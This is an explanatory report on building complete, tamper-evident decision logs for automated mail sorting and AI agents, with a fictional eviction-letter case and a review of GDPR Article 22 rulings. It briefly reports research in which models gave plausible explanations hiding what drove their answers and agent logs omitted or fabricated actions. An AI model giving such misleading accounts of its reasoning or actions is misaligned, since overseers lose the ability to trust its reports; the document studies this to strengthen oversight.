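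Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues found that models' explanations left out what had influenced their answers. The researchers showed the models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to answer (A) to new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Newer models may explain themselves better, but a plausible explanation is not evidence that they do.

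An organisation can test a model's stated reason for a label. If the stated reason for "change of address" is that the sender gave a new address, someone can delete the address from a copy of the letter and run it through the model several times. If the label stays the same, the address did not decide it. If a reviewer saw the stated reason, the log should still keep it under an accurate heading, such as "explanation shown to reviewer", because it may have persuaded the reviewer.

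In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) accepts that a log of a machine-learning system holds its inputs and outputs but not how the model got from one to the other. He suggests asking instead what the system had authority to do, including whether someone had approved this version for this kind of letter at this threshold, and whether a person could override it. These questions fall short of the one the complainant asked, but a record can answer them.

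### Systems that take several steps

An agent may respond to one letter by looking up the customer's record, searching the guidance, drafting a reply and sending it. Each use of another program is a "tool call". Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the whole sequence: the input assembled for the model, the model's output, the action the software extracted from it, the tool call and its result, any check that blocked or changed the action, any retries, and what changed afterwards. Each step also needs the ID of the step that led to it.

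Tool call results are easy to overlook because the information seems to be available elsewhere. Suppose an agent looks up a payment, finds the entry "paid", and tells the claimant that her money is on its way. The next morning the bank returns the payment and the entry changes to "failed". A month later, an investigator sees "failed" and concludes that the agent ignored it. Only a copy of what the agent received would show that the entry was "paid" when the agent replied.

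Failed attempts belong in the log for a similar reason. If an agent tried to pass a letter to a member of staff, got no response from the casework system and sent a standard reply instead, the reply alone suggests that the agent never tried. In this case the connection needs repair, and retraining the model would not help.

Several organisations may hold parts of the sequence. For example, a contractor might scan the letter, a software company label it on its own servers, and the agency deal with it. They may be unable to share whole logs for commercial or privacy reasons. Ojewale and colleagues propose that each organisation passes on a signed pointer, a digitally signed reference to an entry in its own log, with a few harmless details such as a version number. An investigator who is allowed to see the entry can then ask for it and check that it is the correct one. Solozobov adds fields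 for any earlier decision used in the present one, the system that made it and how the later system used it. A pointer is useless if the contractor has deleted the entry, so the agency also needs a contract that sets how long the contractor keeps its records and who may see them.

### The eviction letter

A fictional council uses a classifier to sort letters to its housing service. Each letter's scores for all the labels add up to 1, and the letter normally gets the label with the highest score. To protect urgent cases, a letter goes to the emergency housing team if its score for "eviction or homelessness" reaches a set threshold, even when another label scores higher.

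A tenant writes to the council that his landlord is evicting his family and that their address from 19 June will be his sister's flat. He asks whether the council can help before then. The software labels the letter "change of address". A clerk opens it 19 days after it arrived, when the family has left. The tenant complains on 6 July, and an investigator pulls the log for his case.

| Time | Event | Recorded details |
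|---|---|---|
| 4 June, 16.38 | Letter arrives | Case 58213; scan; text as the classifier received it |
| 4 June, 16.40 | Software labels it | "Change of address" 0.47; runner-up "eviction or homelessness" 0.41; settings 15 |
| 4 June, 16.40 | Letter joins queue | Records team; 2,250 letters ahead |
| 4 June, 16.41 | Automated reply | "Thank you for telling us about your new address." |
| 23 June, 12.58 | First human view | Clerk 14 opens the scan |
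| 23 June, 13.06 | Override | New label "eviction or homelessness"; reason: "had to leave by 19 June" |
| 23 June, 14.20 | Outcome | Housing officer phones; family already at the sister's flat |

The settings number leads to a separate history.

| Settings | In force from | Threshold for "eviction or homelessness" | Approved by | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9 March | 0.35 | Head of housing | Launch |
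| 15 | 1 June | 0.50 | Head of customer services | Too many false alarms |

The investigator starts with the stored text, which contains the sentence about the eviction, so the scanning worked. The classifier gave "eviction or homelessness" a score of 0.41, which is above the old threshold of 0.35 but below the new one of 0.50. If the same letter had arrived before 1 June, it would have gone to the emergency team. The investigator can work this out without rerunning anything because the log holds both the score and the threshold.

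The history also shows that raising the threshold to 0.50 in effect switched the extra rule off, though the head of customer services may not have realised this. The rule existed to catch letters in which eviction came second, and when the scores add up to 1, the second-highest can't exceed 0.50.

The threshold put the letter in the wrong queue, and the records team's backlog kept it there for 19 days. The team was opening 180 letters each working day, so a backlog of 2,250 letters took twelve and a half working days to clear, from the morning of 5 June to the middle of 23 June. Other rows show that the emergency team was opening its letters within one working day. Without the backlog, the same wrong label would have delayed the tenant by a day. The clerk whose number appears in the file read the letter properly and corrected the label within eight minutes.

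Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. The council can calculate where the letter would have gone under the old settings because the rule is fixed. A housing lawyer would have to judge whether the emergency team could have kept the family in their home, because that depends on the landlord, the tenancy and the law.

The same fields let the council look for other people in the tenant's position. The investigator searches for every letter since 1 June in which "eviction or homelessness" was the runner-up with a score of at least 0.35, and finds 212. Staff read them all and find 38 that concern an eviction or homelessness, including 11 that nobody had opened before. The council can phone the people who sent those 11 letters the same day.

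The other 174 letters were harmless, which supports the head of customer services' concern about false alarms. Fewer than one in five of the letters that only the old rule would have caught came from people losing their homes. The council may still decide that finding those 38 people justifies reading 174 harmless letters in five weeks, and it now has the figures to decide with. The search can't find letters about eviction that scored below 0.35, which both settings would have missed. To check for those, someone has to read a sample of the rest of the post.

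If the log had contained only the winning label, the council would have had to rerun the classifier on several thousand letters or reread them all.

### Three published designs

An organisation can base its log on published designs. Three from 2026 are useful, though each would have needed additions to capture the whole of the tenant's case.

Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail around the life cycle of a language model. It would have handled the council's threshold change well, because it records approvals and waivers as separate events, each with an owner, a reason and a scope. But its core record has twelve fields, and none is a case number. When the model is in use, the accompanying software logs little more than the time, the speed of the response, and hashes of the request and the reply. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. It can prove that the text hasn't changed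 but can't be turned back into it, so the council could not have searched the hashes for letters about eviction.

The researchers built a small open-source software library that attaches to common tools for training and running models. It includes commands to record an approval and to check that nobody has altered the log. They describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements, and they have not tested the design with auditors. Their two case studies, of a bank and a hospital, are hypothetical.

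Each record in Solozobov's schema covers a single decision, which suits a complaint about one letter much better. Ten fields are compulsory, including a decision ID, the output, the time and whether a person overrode the result. If someone did, the record must also state the original output, the new one, and who changed it, when and why. An incomplete record fails an automatic check. Optional fields cover the inputs and their versions, the model's confidence and the alternatives it considered. The schema has no dedicated field for queue length, though an organisation could enter it as an input.

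He also surveyed more than 25 existing formats and describes eight in detail. Each records only part of what is needed. One format for medical AI, for example, records the model's version and confidence, and a web standard for data records where information came from but not whether a person overrode the result. The closest match was the decision log of Open Policy Agent, a program that checks requests against written rules. It stores inputs, results and the rule version, but nothing about machine-learning models or human overrides. Solozobov concludes that only his own schema covers all the layers he considers necessary. Because he also chose those layers, the survey is more convincing as a guide to what the other formats lack than as a ranking.

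Solozobov has published the schema with tools for checking records against it, but he has not measured how it performs in a working system. His speed figures are estimates based on other people's tests of much smaller records. The schema also excludes systems that generate open-ended text, so it doesn't cover automated replies.

Solozobov's proposal to keep three levels of detail is risky for a system that sorts letters. Routine decisions get the lightest record, which has no input, score or model version, and only decisions that meet some trigger get more. If the council had used an urgency flag as the trigger, the tenant's letter would have got the lightest record because the software had failed to flag it. A trigger for low scores would have saved the details of the tenant's letter, but it would miss mistakes with high scores. Solozobov recommends fuller records for every decision by a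 system that is high-risk under the AI Act, but most mail sorters are not.

The third design, which is more a principle than a design, came out of an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. Researchers, companies and government bodies set out ten principles for managing AI agents. One is auditability, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. Under this principle, developers should log inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and the agent's written reasoning. Deployers should adapt the logging to their circumstances and protect the logs, and whoever runs the coordination between agents should keep the audit trails linked across organisations. The principle includes examples of what companies already do, but no list of fields, no software and no test. Logging the written reasoning is sensible as long as nobody treats that reasoning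 as the cause of the output.

| | Record describes | What exists | What nobody has tested | Missing for the eviction letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | An event in a model's life | Small program library | Overhead; use by auditors | Case number, scores, queue |
| Solozobov | One decision | Schema and checking tools | Speed in a working system | Queue; scores in the lightest records |
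| Singapore principle | An agent's steps | Written guidance | All of it | A list of fields |

Unlike the other two, the Singapore principle includes a view of the log for the agent's users. A council could go further and offer one to the people who write to it. If the tenant had been able to see "sent to records team, not yet opened" on 8 June, he would probably have phoned.

It makes sense for most organisations that sort letters to combine the designs. They can record each decision as in Solozobov's design, keep a history of settings and approvals as in that of Ojewale and colleagues, and add the state of the queue, the retrieved documents and the text of replies.

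### How much space the records take

The DWP's tool for urgent journal messages handles about 2 million messages a month. If each record took up 2 kilobytes, enough for the basic fields and a short message, a month's records would take up 4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. If each took up 50 kilobytes, with retrieved documents and drafts, the total would be 100 gigabytes a month, or 1.2 terabytes a year, which fits on a single ordinary hard drive.

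Solozobov's estimates of record size support the same conclusion. His lightest record takes 200 to 500 bytes, the middle one 2 to 5 kilobytes and the fullest 5 to 20 kilobytes. If the DWP kept the fullest record for each of its two million messages a month, it would need at most 40 gigabytes a month. He proposed the lighter records for systems that make decisions at very high speed, and considers full records infeasible only above roughly 100,000 decisions a second. The DWP receives less than one message a second on average.

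Scanned images are larger than text, but an organisation that scans its post already stores them, so the log needs only a reference. The organisation can also store each version of a guidance page once and put a reference in each record. Thousands of replies draw on the same few pages, so this will shrink the 50 kilobytes considerably.

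## How to keep the log complete, unaltered and lawful

The council found 38 misrouted letters about evictions by searching its log. The search could find only letters that were in the log, and the logged scores were reliable only if nobody had changed them since. If the council had kept records for only 30 days, it would have deleted the tenant's record before he complained.

A log can fail in three separate ways, and a check for one failure won't reveal the others.

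| Failure | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The software never wrote the record | A classifier restarts and labels 40 letters without logging them | Compare the log, case by case, with a list that the sorting software did not write |
| Someone changed the record later | A manager lowers a score after a complaint | Recalculate the log's hashes and compare the latest with a copy held outside the organisation |
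| The organisation deleted the record too soon or kept it too long | Logs last six months but people have a year to claim | Compare the oldest record still held, and the newest one deleted, with a written retention schedule |

### Comparing the log with a second list

A missing entry leaves no visible gap in a log, so finding it requires comparing the log with a second list of the same cases. This could be the scanner's list of documents for letters, the phone company's records for calls, and the outgoing mail server's records for replies.

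The comparison, which auditors call reconciliation, has to match individual case numbers, because totals can agree by accident. Suppose the scanner passes on 1,204 letters on a Monday and the log has 1,204 entries. Matching case numbers might show that six letters have no entry and six others have two, because the classifier restarted and processed a batch twice. The comparison also has to run in both directions, to find letters that were never logged and entries with no matching letter, which may be duplicates, tests or fabricated.

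The second list needs to come from a separate program, because if one supplier's program both lists the letters and labels them, a single fault can remove a letter from both records. Even a separate scanner can't list an envelope that fell behind it, so someone should occasionally count a day's post by hand.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to have a second writer for the log, using AI agents that fix software. In all 16 products they examined, the program that runs the agent was also the only writer of the record of what the agent did. In 19 of 28 runs, one widely used program, run as released, left out actions that the model had requested. The researchers then altered one item in each of 115 records. Panels of three people, who saw only the records, judged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals to be altered. On a separate set of runs,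 an automatic comparison with a list kept outside the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. A mail sorter is simpler than a coding agent, so its log may have fewer gaps, but reading the log won't show whether it does.

Missing records also limit what an organisation can claim. Suppose an agency says that staff approve every reply. If the approval log is complete, one reply without an approval disproves this. To support the claim, the agency needs an independent list of every reply sent and an approval for each. Zhao (2026) sets out this requirement, with proofs, in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. If the agency has lost an hour of its approval log, nobody can tell whether staff approved the replies sent in that hour. Zhao advises auditors to leave that question open and report the lost log as a separate finding.

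### Numbering records without gaps

Consecutive numbers make some losses visible without a second list. If entry 618 follows entry 616, one is missing.

The scanner should number the letters on arrival. If the log numbers its own entries, a letter that never reaches the log gets no number and leaves no gap. The scanner also needs to report its final number each evening, because a loss at the end of the series leaves no gap either. If the last 50 of 1,204 entries disappear, the rest still run from 1 to 1,154.

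Many databases skip a sequence number when a write fails. These gaps are harmless, but staff who see them every day learn to ignore all gaps, including important ones.

### Waiting for the record or acting first

Software can act on a letter and write the record in the background, or it can wait to act until the record is on disk. Acting first is faster, but if the system crashes before the record is saved, the action has no record. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that no design can avoid this trade-off, and measures it.

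Beshane built a prototype that checks each request to an AI system against a written rule, records the decision and returns a digitally signed receipt. The receipt shows whether the record had reached permanent storage. In the fast mode, the program hands the record to the operating system and carries on, and the receipt carries a warning that the record might not survive a crash. In the two stricter modes, the program waits until the computer reports that the record is on disk. Beshane tested the prototype on one Apple computer with four requests in progress at a time.

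| | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check, no record | 0.001 milliseconds | 1.7 million |
| Record not yet on disk | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| Record on disk first (two modes) | 16 milliseconds | 240 and 244 |

Waiting for the disk made the system about 112 times slower. Handling more requests at once did not help, because the program writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The rate stayed near 243 a second with one, four or eight requests in progress, so each one waited longer when there were more.

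This is still far faster than most organisations that sort letters need. At 242 records a second, the prototype could store a record for each of the DWP's 2 million monthly journal messages in about two hours and twenty minutes. A delay of 16 milliseconds makes no difference to a letter that will wait days for a clerk, so a mail sorter has little reason to act before the record is stored.

If a write fails, the prototype stops instead of skipping a record number. When it restarts, it checks that no record number is missing and does not open the log if one is. Reading and checking 100,000 records took about a second. If the same request arrives twice, the prototype returns the original decision without writing a second record, which would have prevented the council's six duplicates.

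These are a developer's own measurements of a small prototype, with one rule, one machine and no network. Beshane admits that the released software for an earlier version did not reproduce its published performance figures, and the new claims are deliberately narrower.

If the log fails completely, an organisation has to decide what to do beyond waiting. CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces a control from the US government's security catalogue that requires an organisation to alert a named person and choose a further step, such as shutting the system down, overwriting the oldest records or carrying on without records. Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* gives a stricter version, which requires a full or partial shutdown, or a reduced service, unless another log is available.

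When the software can't write to the log, the right response depends on what harm a delay would do. An automated reply can wait an hour and can't be recalled once sent, so the software should hold it. An ambulance service can't stop grading calls because a disk is full, so it needs a second log, even if only on paper. Any entries staff type in afterwards should show when they were typed. Overwriting the oldest records is a poor choice in both cases, because people may complain months after the event.

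Storing the record first leaves a smaller problem. If the program crashes after storing "reply sent" but before sending the reply, the log describes a reply that nobody received. The program can avoid this by storing "ready to send" before it sends the reply and "sent" afterwards. The mail server's list can confirm the second entry.

### A chain of three records

Altering a text changes its hash. In a hash chain, the software calculates each record's hash from that record's content and the previous record's hash. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones, which are commonly 32 bytes long.

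| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case 58213, score for eviction 0.41 | None | 7f3a |
| 2 | Case 58214, score for eviction 0.02 | 7f3a | c91e |
| 3 | Case 58215, score for eviction 0.08 | c91e | 20bd |

Suppose the head of customer services wants to hide the effect of raising the threshold, and changes the tenant's score in record 1 (case 58213) from 0.41 to 0.31. The letter would then appear to have missed the old threshold of 0.35 as well, so raising the threshold would look harmless. But the edit changes the hash of record 1 to e604, while record 2 still contains the original hash, 7f3a, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. Deleting record 2 would also be detectable, because record 3 would contain a hash that no longer matches any record.

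Someone with full control of the log can get round this by recalculating every later hash. Record 2 now contains e604 and gets a new hash, record 3 changes in turn, and the chain is consistent again but ends in 5d17. On an ordinary computer, this would take seconds even for 2 million short records. Only someone who knows that the chain used to end in 20bd can detect the forgery. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a chained log for AI agents, acknowledges that a complete rewrite is detectable only against a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere.

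### Proving that one record is among 2 million

To link one record to the latest hash in a chain, an outsider has to work through every later record. A Merkle tree makes this process much shorter.

In a log of four records, A, B, C and D, the software hashes each record, then hashes A's and B's hashes together to get AB, and C's and D's to get CD. It then hashes AB and CD together to get a single code for all four records, called the root. To prove that C is in the log without showing the other three records, the agency gives the claimant's adviser C, the hash of D, and AB. The adviser hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash to get CD, hashes that together with AB, and checks that the answer matches the root.

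The proof for four records took two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Twenty hashes cover up to 1,048,576 records and 21 cover up to 2,097,152, so a log of 2 million needs 21. At 32 bytes each, these hashes take up 672 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text.

The technique is well established. In *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify publicly auditable logs of the certificates that identify secure websites. According to *Right to History* (2026), this kind of log now protects billions of certificates.

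A tree can prove that a record is present, but it doesn't help someone whose letter has no record. A signed receipt in the agency's acknowledgement would help, because the woman's adviser could present it and ask for the matching record. If the agency couldn't produce that record, the failure would itself be evidence.

### Who holds the latest hash

The agency has to send the latest hash, or root, to someone it cannot instruct, such as an audit office, an ombudsman or a commercial timestamping service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust an organisation that runs its own append-only log. It proposes a blockchain but accepts that timestamping services and other shared logs may do a similar job. The outside party receives only a 32-byte hash, not the letters, so the arrangement costs little and reveals almost nothing.

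The less often the agency sends the hash, the longer it has to rewrite the log. If it sends one each evening, someone could still alter that day's records in the afternoon. Most complaints arrive weeks later, so a daily hash is probably enough for letters.

A dishonest agency could also keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to the claimant. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes the usual defence, in which several independent witnesses sign each new root before anyone accepts it. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, uses a similar arrangement for website certificates, in which outside parties check the log and may keep a copy. A simpler arrangement would probably be enough for a benefits agency. An ombudsman could publish the agency's root every evening, so that everyone compares the log with the same number.

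None of this shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one agent program and then made the program write false records. In 14 runs the record left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it included a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28. Similarly, if a sorting program fills in "reviewed by clerk 14" whenever a case closes, the hashes will preserve a record of a review that never happened. The only way to detect a false entry is to compare it with other evidence, such as the record of who opened the scan or the letter the claimant received.

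### Keeping enough, but not too much

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, an organisation must be able to show that it handles people's data properly. It must also hold no more personal data than its purpose requires, a rule known as data minimisation. A log that copies every letter would help the organisation show proper handling, but could easily breach data minimisation.

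The most useful guidance is *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), a recommendation from CNIL, the French data protection authority. It was written for logs that record which staff viewed or changed personal data, so it fits the record of human actions better than the record of labels and scores. CNIL recommends logging a reference to the data instead of a copy, and keeping the log on separate equipment where the main system can add records but not overwrite them.

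A reference in the log is useful only while the original exists, so the log and the casework system need matching deletion dates. If the casework system deletes the software's input text after three months, the log will point to nothing when a complaint arrives in the fourth month.

Pseudonyms reduce the risk further. The agency can replace the sender's name in the log with a code and have another team keep the list that links codes to names. Someone looking for recurring faults rarely needs the names. The data is still personal, though, because the agency can link it to someone. Hashing names is a weak substitute, because anyone with a list of likely names can hash them all and look for a match.

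Deleting a record breaks a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content and calculating the chain from a hash of it. After the retention period, the system wipes the encrypted content but leaves the row in place, so the chain still passes its check. An agency could also encrypt each letter with a separate key, held by a team that doesn't run the log, and destroy the key when the retention period ends. This works only if the agency also destroys every backup of the key. A regulator might still treat what remains as personal data, especially if the original text was short enough to guess.

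The log should also record who reads it. An investigator who opens the tenant's letter should have to enter a complaint number, and somebody should look into searches that have none.

### How long to keep it

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs can end well before the deadline for a legal claim. According to the Belgian law firm Claeys & Engels, a claim arising from an employment contract is in principle possible until a year after the contract ends. Suppose a call centre in Belgium uses high-risk software that allocates calls according to how staff behave. On 10 January 2028 the software moves a woman to the calls least likely to end in a sale, and on 31 March her employer dismisses her for poor sales. She has until 31 March 2029 to sue. If her employer keeps logs for exactly six months, it deletes the January record on 10 July 2028, almost nine months before her deadline, and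 the record of her last shift six months before it.

Regulators differ on how long logs should be kept. CNIL recommends six months to a year for ordinary access logs, and accepts up to three years in most cases where an organisation needs them to detect misuse by its own staff. Swiss law requires at least a year for the logs it covers, according to the *technical recommendations for logging in accordance with Article 4 DPO* (2023) from the Swiss data protection commissioner (FDPIC). Noëlle Lenoir Avocats' *The retention period of employees personal data* criticises French retention rules for not always taking long limitation periods into account.

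That criticism has some force, but the 2021 recommendation allows periods longer than its headline figure for managing litigation and for being open with the people the data concerns, provided the organisation writes down precise reasons. An organisation can easily give such reasons for a decision log whose stated purpose is to answer complaints. CNIL does not accept the limitation period for crimes staff might commit with the data as a sufficient reason on its own.

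If people had 12 months to take a complaint to an ombudsman, a council might choose periods like these, counted from the outcome of the case.

| Part of the record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text the software received, encrypted | 15 months | Time to complain, plus three months for the ombudsman to request it |
| Clerk's identity | 15 months | The same |
| Labels, scores and queue times, under a pseudonym | 3 years | Finding recurring faults |
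| History of settings | As long as any record refers to it | The scores mean little without it |
| Anything under complaint or claim | Until the case and any appeal end | Evidence |

Counting the retention period from the outcome matters because cases can wait in a queue for months. If a letter waits five months and the council keeps the record for six months from the day the letter was labelled, the sender has only one month after someone first reads it before the record is deleted. To apply the last row, a person or program has to suspend deletion as soon as a complaint arrives, including at any contractor that holds part of the record.

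These periods won't cover every claim. In England, for example, people generally have six years to sue over a broken contract. It would be hard to justify keeping the full text of every letter that long for the few people who sue, so some late claimants will find only the labels and scores.

### When the log records the staff

The log fields that show who could have stopped an error also show how many letters each clerk opens and when. Staff and their unions can reasonably object that managers will use a log meant to hold software accountable to monitor staff. Such monitoring could make the log less reliable as well as intrude on privacy. A clerk who knows that managers count overrides may stop correcting labels, and one who knows that they time each letter may leave it open on the screen while doing something else.

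CNIL (2024) says in its data security guide that using logs to count hours worked is a misuse punishable by law. It tells organisations to consult staff representatives and inform users before logging starts. FDPIC says that organisations must not evaluate access logs to monitor how staff behave. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work (European Commission, *Article 26*), but most mail sorters are not high-risk.

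Banning all checks on staff behaviour would defeat part of the log's purpose, because nobody could then tell a careful review from a single click. A workable compromise is to publish figures by team, store a code instead of each clerk's name, and let an investigator link the code to a person only for a particular case. The organisation should state that it will check reviews this way before it starts collecting data. It should also keep the decision log separate from its security logs, because CNIL regards reusing security logs for anything else as a likely misuse.

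Staff can also benefit from the log, since an overloaded clerk can use it to defend herself. CNIL suggests keeping logs out of reach of the people whose actions they record, to prevent tampering, but a read-only copy of her own entries would give the clerk her evidence without letting her alter the log.

These safeguards are promises by the employer, which also holds the log. Staff representatives can check whether the employer keeps them if they can see the list of who searched the log and why. A manager who looks up clerk 14 without a complaint number will appear on that list.

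## When the law requires a person, an explanation or a way to object

A complete log lets the woman whose payment never came prove that software sent her letter to the wrong team, but it doesn't give her the right to a new review by a person, to an explanation, or to object. Those rights come from other laws, most of which cover only decisions with serious effects. Some of them also stop applying once a member of staff has genuinely taken part in the decision, so a complainant may have to find out what staff and software each did before she knows which rights she has.

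### The three tests in GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software takes alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained when it applies in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. A case has to pass three tests:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
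3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The CJEU called this a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects. When an exception applies, the person must still be able to get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency will usually need a law that authorises the automation, and that law must provide the same safeguards. If the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

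The second test covers any automated processing, so a fixed rule that falls outside the AI Act can still breach Article 22. An article in the National Law Review warns that a person's nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to take a decision outside Article 22. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, a March 2025 draft from the Dutch data protection authority said that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when a case warrants it.

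### A refusal, a risk flag and a queue position

A refusal is the easiest case. Suppose software compares a claim for help with rent against the claimant's recorded income and emails her a refusal that nobody has read. The email decides her claim, no person took part, and she loses money, so the refusal meets all three tests.

The part-time worker who read that people in work have no claim is in a weaker position, because he only asked a question and the agency can say that it gave him information and decided nothing. If he typed a general question into a chat window without logging in, the software may not have processed personal data about him, in which case the GDPR doesn't apply. If he had logged in and the reply drew on his record, he would have lost the same money, but he could argue that the agency had in effect told an identified person that he was not entitled.

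The delay caused by a risk flag is best considered separately from the final decision. Suppose a tool flags a request for an advance payment as possible fraud, and a caseworker then examines the request properly and refuses it. A person made the final decision, but the payment stopped when the flag appeared, before anyone had looked at the request. A hold of a few hours would hardly count as a significant effect, but one that outlasts the emergency the advance was meant for probably would.

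A queue position usually meets the second test, because staff who take whichever case is at the top have not reviewed the order. It's less clear whether a place in a queue is a decision, or whether waiting is a significant enough effect. The SCHUFA judgment is the main authority on both points.

### How a credit score became a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it made no decisions itself, because its business customers chose whom to contract with.

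The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score was itself a decision. It read "decision" broadly, to include acts that affect people in many ways, and treated the effect as significant because the bank drew "strongly" on the score.

The court also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would have a right to an explanation from the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

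### Whether the judgment reaches prioritisation

Someone near the bottom of an automated ranking can use much of this reasoning. Banks followed the SCHUFA score in almost all cases, and staff who always take the top case rely on the ranking even more. The CJEU also refused to treat the score as merely preparatory, a point Lölfing and Boardman put in the title of their law firm note, *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. Otherwise, organisations could get round Article 22 by calling the automated step preparation. An agency that describes its ranking as administration is making roughly the same argument the court rejected.

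The agency can reasonably reply that a low credit score in effect decided whether OQ would get the loan, whereas a low rank determines only how soon someone will look at a claim. Another article in the National Law Review takes SCHUFA to mean that the score must in fact make the person ineligible, and a claimant at the bottom of a queue is still eligible. The gap in protection is also smaller, because an agency that ranks its own claims can explain both the ranking and the final decision. Every busy office also has to put people in some order, and if each position counted as a decision, a clinic would need one of the three exceptions for its appointment list.

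The third test resolves the worry about the clinic, since most waits don't affect anyone significantly. It also weakens the agency's main argument, because if a claim for help with rent waits until after the eviction, the claimant has in practice lost what she applied for, whatever the agency decides later. The better reading is probably that a ranking counts as a decision when staff follow it without examining the basis for it and the wait itself causes a serious loss. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle this, because it concerned a score that led to refusals. An agency can't tell in advance which claimants will suffer such a loss, so it would be prudent to treat the whole ranking as covered wherever long waits can do serious harm.

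The woman's letter is a harder case than a ranked claim because the label described her letter, and the agency never used it to judge her. Article 22 doesn't require a judgement of the person's character or circumstances, but the examples in the GDPR's recitals, such as an automatic refusal of credit, all involve one. She would have to show that the label in effect left her without money, and to do that she needs the dates on which staff opened her letter.

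### The Uber fine

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), applied Article 22 to temporary effects when it fined Uber €824,990,000. CNA, carrying a Reuters report, dates the decision to 17 August 2026. The AP published it four days later. A French human rights group started the case in 2020 by complaining to CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case passed to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

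Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. If it flagged possible fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour or accepting trips without meaning to complete them, it suspended the driver's account. Low ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. Paganini (2026), in *When the Algorithm Fires You*, quotes the AP's statement that "There was no human assessment here" and that this went on from 2018 to 2022. Some reports, including DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026), give 2020 to 2022.

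The AP found that Uber had taken prohibited automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, say the decisive point was that nobody assessed the case before Uber closed the account. Uber could lawfully score and remove drivers, but in the AP's view a person had to assess the case before removal. The AP says Uber has since stopped the violations.

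Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. DutchNews reports that Uber said it "no longer" permanently deactivated accounts through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did, but this is the newspaper's paraphrase and may not reflect what Uber meant. Neither Uber nor the AP had published the full decision when The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* appeared, so outsiders could not compare the evidence.

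Good records of human review could settle the disagreement, and the GDPR requires Uber to be able to show that it complied. If Uber can produce a record for each permanent deactivation showing who reviewed it, when and on what information, its denial will carry weight on appeal.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud. The AP has not published a total. The AP based the fine on turnover, which PPC Land puts at about €44.5 billion for 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that, and the legal maximum is 4%. PPC Land reports that Uber has filed an appeal, while Reuters reported only that it would appeal. CNA notes that years of appeals often reduce or eliminate such fines.

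For people in queues, the finding about suspensions matters more than the one about permanent removal. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP counted temporary deactivations as automated decisions with significant effects because a blocked driver can't earn. A claimant whose money is held up by a flag can make the same argument. The comparison is imperfect because Uber's drivers lost income they already had, while many people in a queue are waiting for something they have not yet received. It is much closer when an existing benefit stops while a flagged case waits for a caseworker.

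### What counts as an explanation

If Article 22 applies, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU court explained what this means in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data to reach that result.

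Sending her the formula or a long description of every step would not have been enough, because she could not have used either to understand the result. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the outcome. It also rejected a blanket defence of trade secrecy. A company that says the explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

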